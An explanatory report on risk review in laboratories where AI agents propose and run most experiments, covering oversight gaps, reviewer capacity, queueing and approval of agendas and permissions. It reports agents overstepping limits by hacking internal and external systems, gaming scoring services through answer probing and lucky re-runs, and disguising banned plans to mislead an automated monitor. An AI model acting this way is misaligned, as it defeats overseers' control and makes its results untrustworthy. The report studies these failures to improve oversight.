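# Research risk review when AI agents run most laboratory experiments

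## How AI agents came to run experiments, and what risk review is for

In a risk review, someone other than the experimenter asks what harm an experiment could do and has the power to change or stop it. Universities and companies have long reviewed work on pathogens, toxic chemicals and human volunteers in this way. The system depends on the pace of human work. A researcher usually takes days or weeks to prepare an experiment, so a colleague can find an hour to read the plan.

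In some laboratories, AI agents propose, launch and analyse experiments faster than people can read about them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, a compute cluster (a large group of linked processors) or laboratory robots. An experiment here means one launched piece of research work with its own question, its own code or protocol, and its own result. The best-documented cases are companies that build AI systems and use them in the research behind the next ones. Self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, face the same problem with physical materials.

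### From suggesting code to running studies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes how work changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, employees wrote code and documents themselves. For the next two years, they asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their editors. They then began using agents that could write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.

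Writing code is only part of running experiments, and two of the company's tests bear on the rest. With each new model, Anthropic staff hand Claude a program that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude has to rewrite the program, run it, time it and try again, which makes a miniature research loop with a goal that people have fixed. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The size of these multiples depends on how much slack the starting program had, so they say little about speedups in real training.)

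The other test was open-ended. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety research. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

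### One experiment, step by step

This report uses an invented laboratory as its running example. The laboratory's agents launch 5,000 experiments a week, or about one every two minutes, day and night. It has ten reviewers, who each have 20 hours a week for review. A careful review takes 30 minutes, so together they can review 400 experiments a week, or 8 per cent of those launched.

The invented laboratory works on language models that repair faulty software. One of its agents reads last week's results and comes up with the idea that a small model might repair more faults if it trained on an extra set of corrected programs. A researcher had already written the research agenda, a statement of questions and methods under which many experiments may run, and the agent looks for ideas within it.

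Real companies keep a similar division for now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents write, and that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. To gauge how secure that human role is, Anthropic staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked Claude models to suggest a next step from the same point. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The five-month gain is evidence that the models improved, but not that they choose better than people in general.

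Once it has its idea, the agent in the invented laboratory files an experiment declaration, a structured form that describes the planned experiment, the resources it needs, and the expected result. The agent enters the model, the dataset, the processor time it wants, and a prediction that the model will repair a few per cent more faults. People design the form and decide which answers matter.

The declaration then joins the approval queue, the list of proposals awaiting a decision. An automated reviewer, which may be an AI system or a plain set of rules, approves it, refuses it or passes it to a person. In this case the proposal involves a small model and a familiar dataset and requests little processor time, so the automated reviewer approves it within seconds and no person reads it. People write the rules and decide the cases that the automated reviewer passes to them.

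The agent launches the experiment on the cluster, watches for crashes and restarts what fails, with a person at most on call. Large training runs often need improvised interventions, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that data on how well AI systems can help with them remain limited. At Anthropic, an online monitor also checks every agent action before execution, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Such a monitor can stop a forbidden action, but somebody still has to decide before launch whether the experiment as a whole is worth its risk.

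While the experiment runs, the invented laboratory's systems store its code, data and outputs, and the agent's steps. They also store its lineage, the record that links it to the agent, person, declaration, code, data and earlier experiments it came from. People read a small part of these records, mostly after something has gone wrong.

The agent then compares the result with its prediction and writes a summary. Suppose the model repairs 3 per cent more faults, as the agent expected, but also finds twice as many exploitable security holes as any earlier model of its size, which nobody expected. A model that is better at spotting faults may also be better at spotting the ones an attacker can use. The security finding should be escalated, meaning passed to a named person with the authority to stop or change the work. But if nobody asked for a security test, the agent may never run one, and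 the laboratory will not know that it has a more dangerous model.

If nothing is escalated, the agent files its next declaration, perhaps for the same training on a larger model. This loop can repeat several times in a night. People become involved again when they judge which results to trust or decide that a line of work is finished.

### How much of the research agents now do

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time, for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

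Running time is a loose guide to output, because an agent can run for eight hours and achieve little. OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. In the six months before the publication, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute grew a great deal over the same period, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

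Anthropic instead rated tasks in its R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so a person still closely directed the largest share. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

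About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month. The online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A separate system that reads transcripts afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per thousand. At that rate, Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and about one in every one to two million reaches a person through this channel. People see more than that because engineers also watch the agents they start themselves, but these figures include no comparable count for that.

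Both companies measured themselves, and both used AI systems to help grade the results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries a risk. The two headline numbers can't be converted into each other because one is in hours and the other is a share of work.

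In November, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings as showing that people remained in control of the process and used the models largely as research assistants. This supports the general picture of heavy AI assistance with people still directing the work, though METR's estimate is of the pace of improvement, not the share of work that Claude leads.

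Outside review also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to verify, but argued that the details would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on access to the private report, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. The reviewers were less comfortable about the company's early-warning threshold, which they thought it plausible those models had already crossed.

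### What review should catch

An experiment can produce a dangerous capability or reveal one that already existed. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have cyber capabilities that the company's safety framework classes as critical, and OpenAI required researchers to run the model in higher-security environments. The invented software-repair experiment has a harmless purpose, but its side effect carries the same risk on a small scale.

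Agents can also act outside their scope, whatever the purpose of the experiment. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that hosted its training. Ghaffary recounts in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's agents had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. Reading plans before launch gives little protection against such actions, because a plan describes only the work an agent declares it will do. A person or software has to compare the plan with what the agent then did.

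Wrong results do damage that is harder to notice, since later experiments build on them. Chan and colleagues list several causes: limited ability, training data poisoned by an adversary, and reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task. Correct results can also mislead. The method behind the 97 per cent in Anthropic's April project did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and an agent that relied on that figure alone could launch dozens of follow-up experiments on a supervision method that does not work reliably at that scale.

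All these experiments share compute, which an agent can waste on pointless runs or divert to an unapproved purpose. Controls on one kind of work can also shift compute to other work. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the share of processors going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 per cent, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers did this openly and with good reason, but a reviewer who watched only Astra would have wrongly concluded that research had slowed.

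Physical harm matters most where robots handle materials. A faulty protocol can start a fire or release a toxic gas. Staff can usually stop a software experiment by killing a process, but a chemical reaction may keep going once it has started.

A review process that delays all research also delays safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could do such research, helping to build defences against dangerous AI systems.

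### The oversight gap

How much review is enough? Chan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for the question. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which takes in expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the demand and the oversight that people actually achieve:

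oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave capacity out of the formula. Capacity limits what people can achieve, but an organisation may have capable reviewers and leave them idle to save money or through negligence. The researchers also consider only what raises or lowers demand, not how large it is in absolute terms, because people disagree about how much productivity is worth giving up for safety.

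Automation can make risk review easier or harder. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, or on making models more capable, which raises the demand for review. A company may also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to do reviews. Agents' work is easier to audit than a person's because they leave behind logs, written reasoning and internal model states, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not tolerate. But people who no longer do the hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice errors, and the results may become harder to follow, for instance because they use novel mathematics.

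It is unclear whether agents make more mistakes than people, and the answer may change with each model. It is clearer that agents generate more experiments, code and decisions per week. If progress speeds up, each decision may also carry higher stakes, because each new model is a bigger step from the last.

As agents wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck. The company then had an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. A retrospective analysis found that this tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website. That is a considerable gain for a check that takes no human reviewer's time, but other checks would still be needed to catch the remaining two thirds.

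The invented laboratory can illustrate these terms if oversight is counted in reviews, which is a simplification. Suppose its managers want a careful human review of every experiment. Demand is then 5,000 reviews a week, and capacity is 400. If the reviewers lose some hours to meetings and complete 300, the gap is 4,700. Using every available hour would reduce the gap by only 100. Closing it by hiring alone would take 167 reviewers instead of ten, with each still completing 30 reviews a week. If the managers instead decide that only 600 experiments a week need human review, the gap falls to 300, even though the reviewers complete no more reviews. This reduction is sound if the managers have picked the right 600. If the software-repair experiment was among the other 4,400, they missed an experiment that needed review and underestimated both demand and the gap.

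## Measuring the number of experiments and the reviewers' capacity

To calculate its oversight gap, a laboratory must know how many proposals need review and how many careful reviews its staff can do in a given time (its reviewer capacity). Both numbers are easy to get wrong, because proposals differ greatly in size and a reviewer who falls behind can read faster instead of admitting that the queue is too long.

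### What to count

A laboratory should count proposals by type and record how many reviewer-minutes a proposal of each type takes. In the invented laboratory, a repeat of last week's run with one changed setting and a request to train a model on known software exploits each count as one experiment, but the exploit request may take three times as long to review. Suppose managers send 600 experiments a week to human reviewers, and that 500 take the usual 30 minutes and 100 take 90. The reviewers then need 400 hours, but a laboratory that assumed 30 minutes for every experiment would plan for only 300.

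*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, proposes "reviewer capacity thresholds". An organisation sets the largest load one reviewer can sustain in each period at each level of risk. It then tracks approvals per hour, the share of seeded faults (known bad items) that reviewers catch, and the four measures below. Each can also change for harmless reasons.

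| Measure | Possible sign of overload | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age: how long undecided proposals have waited | It rises week after week | A few hard cases are stuck while the rest move |
| Dwell time: how long a reviewer has a proposal open before deciding | It falls below the time needed to read the proposal | Proposals have become shorter or more alike |
| Override rate: how often a reviewer decides against the automated reviewer's recommendation | It falls towards zero | The automated reviewer has improved |
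| Escalation rate: the share of proposals that a reviewer passes to someone with more authority | It falls while the number of proposals rises | The added proposals are routine |

If dwell time and overrides both fall in the month that proposals double, that is much stronger evidence of overload than either fall alone. Under the framework, an organisation should slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers when the load passes the threshold. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own threshold. They also warn that overload can go unnoticed for a long time, with reviewers approving by reflex well before a specific failure gets through.

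### Where the reviewers' hours go

Reviewers who are scheduled for 20 hours of review may not spend 20 hours reviewing. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, directing AI assistants and reviewing their output. The company would then report the median and mean share of time spent on each activity. Such software raises privacy problems, and it doesn't capture thinking done away from the screen or how much mental effort an hour of review takes.

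Some of the highest-stakes decisions may never enter an approval queue. When managers decide to scale up a training run, divide compute between teams or release a model, an AI system may have shaped the choice. For these decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey that a company could build into the sign-off. It asks whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what human oversight it had. The answers are subjective, and researchers may want to play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. The answers would still show a laboratory which decisions deserve far more than 30 minutes of review.

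Hours are also a poor measure of what review achieves. Chan and colleagues' most demanding measure of oversight is a record of defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how much human review each item received and when someone found the defect. It works better for code than for scientific analysis, where experts may disagree about what counts as a defect.

### Coverage in the invented laboratory

Coverage is the share of experiments that get a careful review:

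coverage = reviewer-hours ÷ (experiments × hours per review)

In the hypothetical laboratory, reviewing all 5,000 weekly experiments would take 2,500 hours. The reviewers have 200 hours a week, so they can cover 8 per cent of the experiments. If the agents double their output to 10,000 and nothing else changes, coverage falls to 4 per cent.

If the managers instead told the reviewers to look at everything, each experiment would get 2.4 minutes, or 1.2 minutes after the doubling, and the weekly report would show 100 per cent coverage. A coverage figure therefore means little without the dwell time.

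### Why proposals wait before reviewers are full

Even reviewers with enough hours in total will have a queue, because proposals arrive at irregular moments. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the simplest case of one reviewer with one queue:

time in system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Time in system is the average time from a proposal's arrival to the decision. Service time is the average length of a review. Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work fills.

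To derive the formula, let S be the service time, W the time in system and λ the arrival rate. When a new proposal arrives, there are on average L others ahead of it, including the one under review. It waits for those L reviews and then for its own, so W = L × S + S. By Little's law, the average number of proposals in the system over a long period equals the arrival rate times the average time each spends there, so L = λ × W. Substituting this into the first equation gives W = λ × S × W + S. Since λ × S is the utilisation, W = S ÷ (1 − utilisation).

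One reviewer in the invented laboratory can do 40 reviews a week, each taking half an hour:

| Proposals a week | Utilisation | Time in system, in multiples of one review | Time in system, in review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 38 | 95% | 20 | 10 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 40 | 20 |

The last step adds one proposal a week and doubles the average delay to 20 review hours. That is a full week for someone who reviews 20 hours a week, so an agent that submits a proposal on Monday would wait on average until the following Monday.

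The formula is exact only under conditions that no laboratory quite meets. Proposals must arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short, a few are very long, and the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict the time left. The reviewer must take proposals in order of arrival, nobody can withdraw one, and the process must have run long enough for the average queue length to stabilize.

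Waits are longer when agents file proposals in bursts and shorter when reviews vary less in length. Sharing a queue has the largest effect. Under the same assumptions, ten reviewers at 90 per cent utilisation who share one queue would decide a proposal in about 50 minutes on average, including the wait, compared with five hours for a lone reviewer. The single-reviewer figures therefore fit best where only one person is qualified to judge a type of experiment.

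When the workload is 100 per cent or more of the reviewers' capacity, the queue never settles at a steady length and the formula no longer applies. If 600 proposals a week need review and the reviewers can do 400, the backlog grows by 200 a week. After ten weeks, 2,000 proposals are waiting, and the reviewers would need five weeks to clear them even if the agents filed nothing new.

### What happened to code review

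The best data on how reviewers cope with a rising load come from software, where a developer submits a change as a pull request and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer, with the help of AI.

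By the end, the company's volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers was 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals surely followed a careful reading, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra load with quick approvals.

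The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that such measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The review figures come from a single company with no comparison group, so other changes there may have contributed to the trend.

Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company acknowledges that lines of code overstate the productivity gain. It explains the bottleneck by Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If writing a change takes nine hours and reading it takes one, even instant writing would make the process only ten times faster. This account is self-reported and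 does not quantify the delay. Anthropic's staff also generate far more ideas than the company can pursue, so proposals are multiplying as well as code.

Open-source projects offer a wider sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers on whether they understand their own work. As background, it compares early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use in both periods. But human comments per thousand lines on these pull requests fell from about four in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026, or 46 per cent of the earlier level. Pull requests with traceable AI use received 1.4, or 36 per cent of that level. Measuring only the share of pull requests reviewed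 would have missed the decline in comments on those without traceable AI use.

Fewer comments per line need not mean less attention. The line counts include generated files, which nobody reads closely, and automated reviewers may now catch small errors that people once pointed out. The share of work reviewed by people fell most clearly among 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more pull requests in a single quarter, from about half in early 2024 to 20 per cent in June 2026. In repositories active throughout the study, however, the June figure was 44 per cent, so much of the fall came from changes in the sample's repositories.

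Evidence from software development suggests that automated review helps reviewers but does not solve the capacity problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13 per cent used it to decide which pull requests deserved attention. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because volume has risen. The time per review may rise as well. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If review time rose in proportion, a 30-minute review would take 33.5 minutes and the invented laboratory's capacity would fall from 400 reviews to about 358.

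Code review is only a stand-in for risk review of experiments. A code reviewer mainly asks whether a change works, which tests can partly answer, but a risk reviewer asks what harm an experiment could do, which no test suite can settle in advance. The length of a code change is also a poor guide to its risk, since one changed line in a configuration file can multiply the size of a training run, while a thousand new lines may only improve charts. Developers can undo a bad merge, but that does not reverse a leak of dangerous results. The code studies are therefore good evidence that reviewers become less attentive as volume rises, but poor evidence of how many minutes an experiment review should take.

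### How long it takes to judge a result

There is less evidence about research itself. Some safety researchers report trouble managing even a handful of agents and say they have failed to notice reward hacking. These are personal accounts, with no count of the faults people missed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a closer test. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional credits for processors. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

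The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, that the dense writing made it hard to tell what mattered, and that the agents had presented negative results from small or synthetic datasets as substantive findings. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran would have missed these problems. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

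The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample, although a second run on one of them, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because in-depth grading takes days of work by an expert on the question, which would also limit how many papers a laboratory could review. Suppose each agent-written paper took 16 hours of reviewer time at the invented laboratory. Its ten reviewers could judge 12 papers a week and would together have eight hours left for reading experiment plans.

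## Choosing what to approve: an experiment, a research agenda or an agent's permissions

When reviewers cannot read every proposal, a laboratory can have them approve something broader than a single experiment. They can approve a research agenda that covers hundreds of experiments, or give an agent permission to take a type of action, such as starting a small training run, without asking each time.

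Suppose that the invented laboratory's 5,000 weekly experiments fall under 25 agendas, that a careful review of an agenda takes eight hours, and that each approval lasts five weeks. The reviewers then spend 40 hours a week on five agenda decisions, each covering about 1,000 experiments. Suppose also that the laboratory has ten kinds of agent and lists 12 types of action for each. Reviewing those 120 entries every 12 weeks, at 12 minutes an entry, takes an average of two hours a week.

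| Unit | What the reviewer sees | Decisions a week | What the reviewer can miss | When the approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | The question, the code or protocol, the resources and the expected result | 5,000 | How the experiment combines with others | When the run ends or the code changes |
| Research agenda | The objective, the methods and the limits on models, data and spending | 5 | What the agents do inside the limits | On a set date, or when the work leaves the limits |
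| Agent permissions | The types of action open to each kind of agent | 10 | The purpose of any particular action | When the task ends, the agent's model changes or somebody withdraws the right |

Reviewing agendas and permissions takes 42 of the reviewers' 200 hours. The remaining 158 would cover the 100 proposals a week that need 90 minutes each, with eight hours to spare. Almost all of the 500 ordinary proposals that the managers wanted people to read would then run under an approved agenda or permission.

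### Approving each experiment

Reviewers who approve experiments one at a time see the most detail but have to make the most decisions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that organisations sometimes put a person in an automated process just to confirm what the machine has already decided. The system wasn't built to respect that person's judgement, so the approval only looks like supervision. Reviewers with 5,000 proposals a week would end up approving them automatically, and approval fatigue can set in at much lower loads. Manheim and Homewood accept that human approval can work, but they expect it to be deliberately designed and supported by an argument for why it works. For experiment review, that argument should at least show that reviewers have time to read the proposals and that their refusals stop experiments.

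Reviewers who approve experiments separately can also miss risky combinations. Suppose one reviewer approves an experiment to find which programming habits lead to security holes, and two days later a colleague approves another that trains a model to spot those habits in other people's software. Neither reviewer sees both experiments. Each makes sense in a laboratory that repairs programs, but together they come close to building a tool for attackers.

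### Approving an agenda and leaving the experiments to agents

In two Anthropic studies, people set the problem and the scoring, and agents designed the experiments. The first is the April 2026 project in which agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), with a shared forum for findings. Anthropic explains that the weak supervisor in this project stands in for people, and the strong model for future AI systems that surpass them.

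The researchers supplied the two models, the datasets and several existing methods as baselines. They removed the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate service to get a score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without one converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with lower scores.

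The researchers did not foresee how the agents would use the scoring service. Each test item had two possible answers. An agent could submit its predictions, change its answer to one item and submit again. Whether the score rose or fell showed which answer was correct. Six submissions are enough to learn five answers this way, and agents did so for the five items they were least sure of. Agents also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In a programming task, they ran the candidate programs to see which worked, without using the weak supervisor.

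The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and carried on. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new data. When they did this, the best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The method that failed to transfer to production scale gained only half a point there, which was within the noise.

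This is drift within an approved agenda. The rules allowed every submission, but together the submissions turned a test into a source of answers. Scale can drift in the same way. The invented laboratory's software-repair agenda might let agents make "small changes" to an approved experiment, and an agent might make each model 10 per cent larger than the last. After 25 steps the model would be nearly 11 times its original size, and nobody would have approved a model that large. The laboratory can prevent this by measuring each change from the experiment that people approved, not from the previous one. Cumulative budgets also help, because they cover the whole series as well as each step.

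Requiring approval for every experiment again would hamper the research. In the April project's development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no set workflow, because the sequence pushed them into full training before they had tried an idea in a small test. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this at full scale. A queue in front of every run could do similar damage, because an agent has a reason to skip a five-minute test if it waits as long as a full training run.

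The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August), built more controls into the agenda. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. People chose the benchmarks and the limits. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

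Before training, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, without results. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not rewrite its reasons afterwards. One automated monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially. The approval applied only to that exact code, so any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator did not score unapproved code.

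The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs. At 30 minutes per method, the invented laboratory's ten reviewers would have needed four weeks to review them, which is a clear argument for automating approval within the agenda. The leading method for each behaviour beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, on deception, agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

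That comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore read it as evidence that agents can try more methods than people can. They also gave 30 runs a human-written idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. This contrasts with the April result, where starting directions helped. The August evidence suggests that people contributed most by setting the problem, the benchmarks and the limits, which a reviewer of an agenda can check.

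The controls did not stop every attempt to cheat. A monitor read the agents' records after each run, and a second AI check of whatever it flagged confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer by disguising a banned plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run, reached the top three for its behaviour. The count includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

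The limits that people had set also had a less visible problem. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with the sample sizes used it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores on following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. A reviewer who checked one method at a time would have passed them all, because each drop alone could be noise, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance.

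### How ethics and biosafety committees handle change

Research committees face the same problem at a slower pace. They approve a protocol, a written plan with a purpose, methods and limits, and the researcher must return to the committee when the plan changes. The closest equivalent in an automated laboratory is a campaign, a limited series of experiments with one objective and one budget, which the laboratory's owner might approve as a whole.

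In the United States, federal rules on human volunteers require a researcher to send the protocol and consent forms to an institutional review board. The researcher may not change the study without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants. One experienced member can approve minor changes on behalf of the board. Riskier studies need renewed approval at least once a year, while many low-risk studies no longer do. Animal committees approve the species, the number of animals and the procedures. They do a new review of each continuing project at least every three years and inspect the animal facilities every six months.

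Biosafety committees follow guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that sort genetic-engineering experiments by hazard. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they begin, others require the researcher to notify the committee when work starts, and many need neither. A laboratory with AI agents could copy the sorting by hazard, the expiry dates and the inspections. Most importantly, it could copy the rule that every amendment starts from the approved plan, which would have caught the model that grew by 10 per cent at a time.

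The committees have weaknesses too. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, disclosed that it had sent a proposal for a fictitious, risky trial of a surgical gel to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. In a study published in 2001, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had second committees review 150 animal protocols again, and the two sets of decisions agreed no more often than chance would predict. Committees also work mostly from documents and depend on researchers to report their own changes. There is little direct evidence of how much harm the committees prevent.

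Reviewing agents' experiments differs from reviewing human-subjects research in three ways. First, a human-subjects protocol may stay the same for months, while an agent can revise its method 20 times in a night, too often for a committee that meets monthly to review each change. Second, US boards assess the risk to participants and are instructed not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, but in AI research the main risk is often the knowledge or model that an experiment produces. Third, a researcher who breaks a protocol can lose a grant or a job. An agent has neither, so a named person has to answer for each agenda.

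### Approving what an agent may do

Permissions apply to every experiment an agent runs, including those nobody thought to declare. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep AI permission lists, which record the actions AI systems may take, such as starting training runs, changing production code, deploying models or opening sensitive data. The lists also record how much human approval each action needs by default, and any notable exceptions. If agents can take significant actions without review, the research may need more oversight, though less so if the agents are very reliable.

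Written rules can also differ from practice. Managers may grant exceptions easily, or the person who must approve an action may approve it without reviewing it. A laboratory can check for this by comparing its written rules with its approval records. If the rules require a person to approve large training runs, but the records show that one person approved 50 of them in ten minutes, agents can in practice start large runs without review.

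The main problem with permissions is that they allow an action whatever its purpose. An agent in the invented laboratory may have permission to read a database of known security holes and to train small models. It needs both permissions to build a better repair tool, but a permission check would also let it use them to build a tool that breaks into software.

An agent's permissions also have to be considered together. Anthropic's engineers have argued that a sandbox must restrict both the files and the network an agent can reach, because a compromised agent can use access to one to get around the restriction on the other. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite this work in the report on AI agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. The report's first principle is least privilege, under which an agent has only the permissions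 its current task requires.

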